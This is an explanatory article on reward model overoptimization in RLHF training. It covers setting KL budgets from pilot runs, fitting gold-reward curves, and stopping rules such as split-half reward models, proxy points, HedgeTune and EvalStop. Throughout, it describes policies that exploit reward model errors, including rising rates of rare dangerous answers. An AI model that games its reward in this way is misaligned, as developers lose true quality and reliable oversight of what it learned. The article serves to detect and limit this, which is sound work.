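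Li and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds, the main part of the error is at most proportional to √(log N / m), where m now stands for the number of responses in the sample. Going from N = 1,000 to N = 1,000,000 raises that limit by only 41%. Their evidence for the normal shape includes examples such as two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem, each with 5,000 scored completions. The bulk of the scores was irregularly distributed, but the upper tail was close to normal. If a reward model's scores had a heavier tail, the method would underestimate the best score at large N.

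Their method can't locate the peak in true reward. To see why, rank responses by proxy score from u = 0 to u = 1, as in the derivation of the best-of-n KL, and let g(u) be the average gold reward at rank u. The average gold reward of best-of-n is then

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\, n\, u^{\,n-1}\, du$$

For large n, only the values of g very close to u = 1 matter. The shape of the proxy's tail shows how high proxy scores go there, but not how good the responses are. A sample of 1,000 responses has less than a 2% chance of containing one from the top 1/60,000 by proxy score, where the response chosen by best-of-60,000 usually falls. Gold scores on the sample therefore can't determine g in that region without an added assumption, such as Gao and colleagues' formula.

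In the earlier example, one response in 1,000 was a trap with the top proxy score. A sample of 100 responses would miss the trap 90% of the time, and the developer would then have no warning that true reward falls at larger n.

Li and colleagues use their predictions to decide which partial answers should get more samples. This is an efficient way to find good responses when the reward model is accurate. But if it is inaccurate, the partial answers with the highest predicted scores can also be the ones where the reward model makes its largest errors, so the method could send more samples to those.

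### Curves that level off

Researchers can also predict how performance grows with more reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a curve that rises with compute and then levels off. Caballero and colleagues extrapolate performance in the video game StarPilot to more training, and test error in mathematics to longer chains of reasoning.

Making these forecasts is a different problem from predicting where gold reward peaks. In a game or a mathematics problem with a checkable answer, the score is close to what the developer wants, so a curve that levels off can describe it reasonably well. Such a curve has no peak, so if its form is fixed in advance, it can't predict a decline, however much early data it is fitted to.

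Early data may not reveal the mistake either. The curve 1.32(1 − e^(−0.825d)) rises towards a ceiling of 1.32 standard deviations. Up to 2.25 nats, or an n of about 25, it stays within about 0.012 of the invented best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25. At 10 nats it predicts a gain of 1.22, but the best-of-n curve has fallen from its peak of 1.00 to 0.66.

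## How would one set a KL budget or stopping point for a new run?

The safest way to set a KL budget is to run a pilot that uses little compute, with the same algorithm and reward model as the planned run, until its gold reward has clearly peaked, and then to check gold reward again as the planned run nears the budget. A fitted curve smooths the pilot's noisy measurements, but it is a poor replacement for measurements past the peak, because the wrong formula can move the predicted peak much further than the noise does. Some open training recipes omit these steps and either fix a penalty strength or drop the KL term.

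### From pilot to budget

For PPO or a similar algorithm, the procedure could go like this:

1. Choose the gold measure and decide how many labels to buy. A judge from a different model family than the reward model is less likely to share its errors. If individual gold scores have a standard deviation of 1, scoring 2,500 responses gives a standard error of 0.02.
2. Train pilots with the planned algorithm, reward model, prompts and length limit, but with a smaller policy. Use several random seeds.
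3. Save about ten checkpoints, evenly spaced in d. At each one, record the raw whole-response KL, the proxy reward and the gold reward. Score the reference policy on the same prompts, so that differences between prompts cancel out.
4. Fit at least two rival formulas, such as the PPO formula and a quadratic in d.
5. Bootstrap the peak. Draw prompts and pilot runs at random with replacement, refit each formula, note where it peaks, and repeat about a thousand times. The spread of those peaks shows how uncertain the estimate is. Resampling only the responses would miss the differences between runs.
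6. Set the budget somewhat below the estimated peak.
7. In the planned run, measure gold reward at half the budget and again at the budget, and keep the better checkpoint.

For best-of-n, a developer can skip the training and read the best n off a curve drawn from one large pool of responses.

If the pilot used the same policy as the planned run, the developer could keep the pilot's best checkpoint and would not need a budget. A pilot is useful when it takes less compute than the real run or when the same reward model will serve several runs. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for two policy sizes, which is the argument for using a small policy in the pilot. But Çağatan and Akgün's 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained stably under a KL penalty while using very little KL, which they take as a sign that budgets vary with model size.

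Small pilot runs already work for tuning other settings. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a small model from the same family as the target to search for good learning rates, penalty strengths and similar settings. Together with early stopping and reuse of saved checkpoints, this made each trial up to 14.9 times more efficient than with existing search methods. In an ablation with a fixed time budget, accuracy was 88.2% with the small model and 86.9% without it. The tasks were mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the result doesn't show that a peak in gold reward carries over from a small policy to a large one.

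If the planned run uses a larger reward model than the pilots, the developer also has to extrapolate β, which makes the budget much less certain. If only the preference dataset has grown, the rule K ~ log(pM) suggests a small increase in the budget.

### How long the pilot should run

The invented PPO curve with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1 peaks at 55 nats. The table shows where a developer would place that peak after pilots of different lengths, each with gold reward measured at ten checkpoints. The measurement errors are independent, with a standard error of 0.02 at each checkpoint. The middle column gives the range within one standard error if the developer fits the correct formula. The last column gives the peak from a quadratic in d fitted to the same curve without noise.

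| Pilot runs to | Predicted peak, correct formula | Predicted peak, quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 14 nats | 39–76 nats | 14 nats |
| 27 nats | 45–66 nats | 22 nats |
| 55 nats | 49–61 nats | 35 nats |
| 109 nats | 52–58 nats | 52 nats |

With a short pilot, the wrong formula, here the quadratic, puts the peak near wherever the data ends. The error is also hard to spot, because in the 14-nat pilot the quadratic stays within about 0.03 standard deviations of the true curve, which is barely more than the noise. In the 109-nat pilot it misses by up to 0.10, so the developer can reject it, but by then the choice hardly matters because both formulas put the peak in nearly the same place.

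Longer pilots also make better use of labels. Running a pilot to 109 nats with only 250 gold scores per checkpoint locates the peak about as precisely as stopping at 27 nats with 2,500. The extra training is moderate, because the square root of KL grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps in Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs. Reaching twice the peak KL therefore takes about 41% more steps than reaching the peak.

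These ranges are too narrow because they leave out variation between runs. If three pilots with different seeds peak at 40, 55 and 80 nats, collecting more gold scores on each won't narrow the forecast for a fourth.

### What a wrong peak costs

Suppose the bootstrap, with run-to-run variation included, gives a 10% uncertainty in α/β. In the invented best-of-n example, a 10% error moves the predicted peak from 4 nats (n = 147) to 3.2 or 4.8 nats (n = 68 or 343). In the PPO example, it moves the peak from 55 nats to 30 or 99. The table shows how much of the peak gain the developer would lose by stopping at the wrong place, assuming the formula is right.

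| Error in α/β | Best-of-n: stops at | Gain lost | PPO: stops at | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30% | 2.0 nats | 9% | 9 nats | 23% |
| −20% | 2.6 nats | 4% | 16 nats | 12% |
| −10% | 3.2 nats | 1% | 30 nats | 4% |
| +10% | 4.8 nats | 1% | 99 nats | 6% |
| +20% | 5.8 nats | 4% | 181 nats | 27% |
| +30% | 6.8 nats | 9% | 330 nats | 75% |

The curve is flat near its peak, so the peak is hard to locate, but stopping slightly before or after it loses little true reward. For small errors in the stopping point, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error.

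With PPO, stopping too late costs more than stopping too early, so the budget should sit below the best estimate of the peak. Let s be the bootstrap's standard deviation for α/β. The log of d at the peak is α/β − 1, so s is also the error in log d. If that error is normally distributed, the budget that keeps the largest share of the peak gain on average is

$$K = \text{estimated peak KL} \times e^{-2s^2}$$

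In the example, 10% uncertainty means s = 0.3, which lowers the budget from 55 to 46 nats but reduces the average loss only slightly, from 4.8% to 4.4%. At 20% uncertainty, the budget falls to 27 nats and the average loss falls from 23% to 16%. The correction therefore matters mainly when the pilot leaves a lot of uncertainty.

None of this helps if the formula is wrong. An earlier example paired the PPO curve with a quadratic that matched it closely up to 16 nats but peaked at 19. If the quadratic were the truth, a run that stopped at 46 nats would have lost about a third of its best gain. The check at half the budget guards against this:

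| KL | Gold gain if the PPO formula is right | Gold gain if the quadratic is right |
|---|---|---|
| 23 nats | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 46 nats | 0.74 | 0.44 |

With 2,500 responses at each checkpoint, the difference between two measurements has a standard error of about 0.03. A rise of 0.05 would be too small to confirm, but a fall of 0.20 would be easy to detect. After a fall like that, the developer would go back to the earlier checkpoint or take more measurements between the two.

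Average gold reward can also barely change while a rare, severe harm becomes more common. Suppose dangerous answers rise from 1 in 100,000 responses to 1 in 1,000, and each lowers gold reward by 10 standard deviations. The average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, half the standard error of an average over 2,500 responses. A sample of that size would contain two or three dangerous answers on average, with an 8% chance of containing none. A developer who worries about such answers needs a separate test that searches for them, with its own limit.

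### Penalty, hard limit or early stopping

A developer can enforce a KL budget with a KL penalty, or by stopping training at the limit and keeping the last checkpoint below it.

In the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues, using a KL penalty instead of early stopping made no measurable difference to gold reward. A stronger penalty only made the KL and the gold score level off sooner. They cautioned that this result may depend on the training settings.

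PPO also keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy. This seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, and Gao and colleagues don't know why.

If the finding holds, early stopping is the simpler choice, because the KL a run will reach can't be read off the penalty strength λ alone. Suppose proxy reward rises linearly with d, the square root of the KL, with slope a. The penalized objective is then ad − λd², which is highest at d = a/(2λ). With a hypothetical slope of 0.35, a budget of 46 nats requires λ = 0.026. If the slope is actually 20% steeper, the policy reaches 66 nats with the same λ.

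An adaptive penalty avoids most of this guesswork. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used one in its standard PPO runs. The penalty strengthens whenever KL exceeds a chosen threshold and weakens otherwise, which keeps KL near the threshold. The threshold then acts as a KL budget, and training can continue after KL reaches it, which helps if the policy can still improve at the same KL.

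A single reading above the KL limit is weak grounds for a hard stop in an expensive run, because KL estimates are noisy and in some runs KL overshoots before it settles. It makes more sense to average several readings and to keep saving checkpoints for a short while after KL crosses the limit.

A KL penalty may still be worth using for stability. Çağatan and Akgün's KL-penalized runs stayed stable at a learning rate that made their entropy-bonus runs overoptimize at all three policy sizes. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared a penalty with no penalty rather than with an entropy bonus.

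### Watching a second reward model

Several methods avoid extrapolation by trying to detect the peak during a run or measure it directly. The one that requires the fewest resources turns Bai and colleagues' split-half check into a stopping rule. The developer trains a reward model on each half of the preference data, optimizes the policy against one, and tracks the policy's score on the other. When the second score stops rising, the policy is probably exploiting errors specific to the first model.

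This requires one extra reward model and no new labels. But each model learns from only half the data, so the policy trains on a worse proxy, and true reward may peak earlier than it would with a reward model trained on all the data.

The two models also share many errors, because they learn from the same labellers and usually start from the same pretrained model. A rising score from the second model is therefore weak evidence that it's safe to continue, but a falling score is a good reason to stop.

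### Stopping at a proxy score

Moskovitz and colleagues set the limit on the proxy reward itself. They call this limit the "proxy point", the value beyond which more proxy reward lowers true quality. In their experiments, they trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, to continue everyday conversations, with one reward for matching the wording of a human reply (the METEOR score) and another for matching its intent. They used other text-quality metrics in place of human judgement.

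"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" first trained PPO without a KL penalty on each of two rewards separately, and quality rose and then fell in both cases. It then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards and took the highest point. That point differed from the pair of separate peaks because the two rewards are correlated, so raising one also moves the other. Constrained training worked better with the joint point than with the separate peaks. A developer who combines several reward models therefore can't rely on the peaks found by training on each one alone.

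The final training method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference policy while holding each reward at its proxy point. Throughout training, the algorithm raises a reward's weight when that reward is below its proxy point and lowers the weight when the reward is above it. The constrained policies reached higher quality than ordinary PPO, which got ten tuning runs, the same number used to find the proxy points. They also held up better when training ran three times as long.

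Setting the thresholds 10% too high or too low gave worse results. For a METEOR score near 0.2, 10% is 0.02, which is a large part of the useful range because the plotted scores only run from about 0.18 to 0.23. This makes it a larger error in practice than the 10% error in α/β that made so little difference in the invented curves.

The main drawback is needing ten runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find the thresholds within a single run twice as long, using Nelder–Mead, a standard search method that tries several pairs of thresholds, measures quality at each and moves towards the better ones. This worked well with far less total training, although one of the searches they plot settled on a local peak. They warn that the range of workable thresholds was small, so the starting guesses may already have included a decent one.

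*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same method to a single learned reward model as a baseline. The researchers trained several unpenalized runs, compared proxy scores with gold scores, and used the most cautious proxy point they found. Choosing that point is similar to setting a KL budget below the estimated peak, but with proxy score in place of KL.

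### A stopping rule with a guarantee

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, but no gold measurements during training. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, with the reward function supplying the weights. The paper can therefore treat each reward function as a direction and measure the disagreement between two reward functions by the angle between them.

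The rule follows from a little geometry. Suppose the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and the policy is currently moving at an angle φ to the proxy. In the worst case the true reward points away from the direction of movement, at an angle of φ + θ. Once that sum exceeds 90°, further movement could reduce true reward. The rate at which the proxy improves is proportional to cos φ, and φ + θ exceeds 90° exactly when cos φ falls below sin θ. So the developer should stop when

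$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times (\text{the fastest possible rate})$$

If θ is 30°, training stops once the proxy improves at less than half its fastest possible rate. Diminishing proxy returns are therefore a warning sign, provided the developer measures them per unit of movement.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. True reward rose and then fell in 19% of the experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as reward could fall under any reward function within the angle. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

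The rule would be hard to apply to a language model. The list would need an entry for every possible response to every prompt, and sampling gives only a rough estimate of the distance moved and takes a lot of computation. The developer also needs a reliable upper limit on θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements, but if the true angle is larger than the estimate, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule suits developers who cannot accept any decline and are willing to give up some possible improvement to avoid one.

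### Calibrating best-of-n directly

For best-of-n, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a method called HedgeTune, which finds the best n from a single set of responses with both proxy and gold scores. It replaces each proxy score with its rank u between 0 and 1, as in the derivation of the best-of-n KL, and looks for the n at which average gold reward stops changing. With g(u) for the gold reward at rank u, the condition is

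$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 0$$

The term 1 + n log u is positive for ranks u above e^(−1/n) and negative below. Increasing n slightly shifts probability from ranks below this threshold to ranks above it, and at the best n the effects on expected gold reward cancel. At n = 147 the threshold is u = 0.993, so the best n depends heavily on gold reward among the top 0.7% of responses.

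So it matters which responses a developer labels. Out of 1,000 random responses, only about seven fall in that top group. Khalaf and colleagues could ignore this problem because their gold judge was a reward model. They used 12,600 scored responses for each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million gold scores. A developer with human labellers would do better to label the winning responses at several values of n.

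On these data, HedgeTune found the peak for best-of-n whenever gold reward rose and then fell. Khalaf and colleagues also tuned a softer version of best-of-n, which picks among the n responses at random but favours those with high scores. With the right degree of randomness, it kept gold reward at its peak at large n, where gold reward from ordinary best-of-n had declined. In an artificial test where the proxy was misleading for only the top 5% of responses, the tuned soft version gained around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

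HedgeTune relies on a theorem that gold reward has at most one turning point as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded gold reward, but it fails for some of them. Suppose gold reward is 1 for responses between the 80th and 98th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.02%, and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n then averages 0.18 at n = 1, 0.71 at n = 10, 0.06 at n = 300 and 0.86 at n = 10,000, so it has two turning points. The theorem does hold for best-of-n if gold reward rises and then falls only once as proxy score increases. A developer can avoid relying on the theorem by plotting average gold reward for every n, which takes no more data than solving for a single turning point.

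### Stopping after two declines

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed *EvalStop*, the simplest of these methods, for cloud platforms where many customers share processors. The platform regularly evaluates each training job on a held-out measure of quality. If the score falls twice in a row, the platform ends the job, keeps the best checkpoint and gives the processors to another customer. The method uses only these evaluation scores and doesn't require fitting a formula.

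The results come entirely from a simulation. In 60% of the simulated RLHF jobs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell, while in the other 40% it kept rising. With an evaluation after every 15% of training, EvalStop stopped 99% of the overoptimizing jobs, and 98% of the jobs it stopped were overoptimizing. Stopping every RLHF job at a fixed fraction of training ended 65% of the jobs that were not overoptimizing. A rule that stopped jobs when the training loss flattened missed more than half of the overoptimizing ones.

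Evaluating every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%. The stopping rule was less reliable when evaluations were noisier. At the highest noise level tested, 81% of the jobs it stopped were overoptimizing, and it caught 70% of all overoptimizing jobs.

Real curves are probably harder to judge than the simulated ones, which follow simple formulas with independent noise. On a flat stretch, three noisy scores will decline in order by chance one time in six, and a series of six will contain two declines in a row about half the time. Stopping on such a false alarm does little harm near a broad peak, because the policy is already about as good as it will get, but early in a run it could forgo much of the possible improvement. Requiring the score to fall at least two standard errors below the previous best would prevent most false alarms,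 though the run would stop a little later.

EvalStop also has to detect the decline before it can respond. This wastes some training but does no lasting damage, because the best checkpoint is still available. EvalStop works well with a KL budget, which the developer can use to decide where to concentrate the evaluations.

### What current recipes do

Public recipes from 2025 and 2026 give little sign that developers set KL budgets from fitted curves. Chen and colleagues report that the recommended settings for VeRL, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, include a KL coefficient of 0.001. When they searched for better settings, they tried coefficients between 0.0005 and 0.005 and chose among them by task accuracy. They also ended a trial early if KL grew too fast for several steps in a row. This rule limits how quickly the policy moves but not how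 far it ends up from the reference policy.

A KL coefficient of 0.001 is very weak. Chen and colleagues used GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation among responses to the same prompt, so the penalty for 100 nats of whole-response KL is roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. With the invented proxy slope of 0.35, the penalty for an extra nat would not match the gain in proxy reward until about 30,000 nats.

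DAPO drops the KL term. Both recipes are for tasks with checkable answers, where there is no learned reward model to exploit. Someone who used either recipe with a learned reward model would have almost no protection against overoptimization unless they also stopped early.

A KL term is still standard in work with learned reward models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) says that KL regularization plays "a pivotal role" in current methods for limiting reward hacking. This is a remark in one research paper, not a survey of developers, and it concerns KL penalties, which do not specify the final KL.

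These sources are research papers and library defaults, so we can't tell from them what large developers do in unpublished runs. A team that evaluates its checkpoints often and keeps the best one may see little need for a KL budget. The pilot procedure is most useful to a team that can't do this because gold labels are expensive or it has to commit to a training length in advance.
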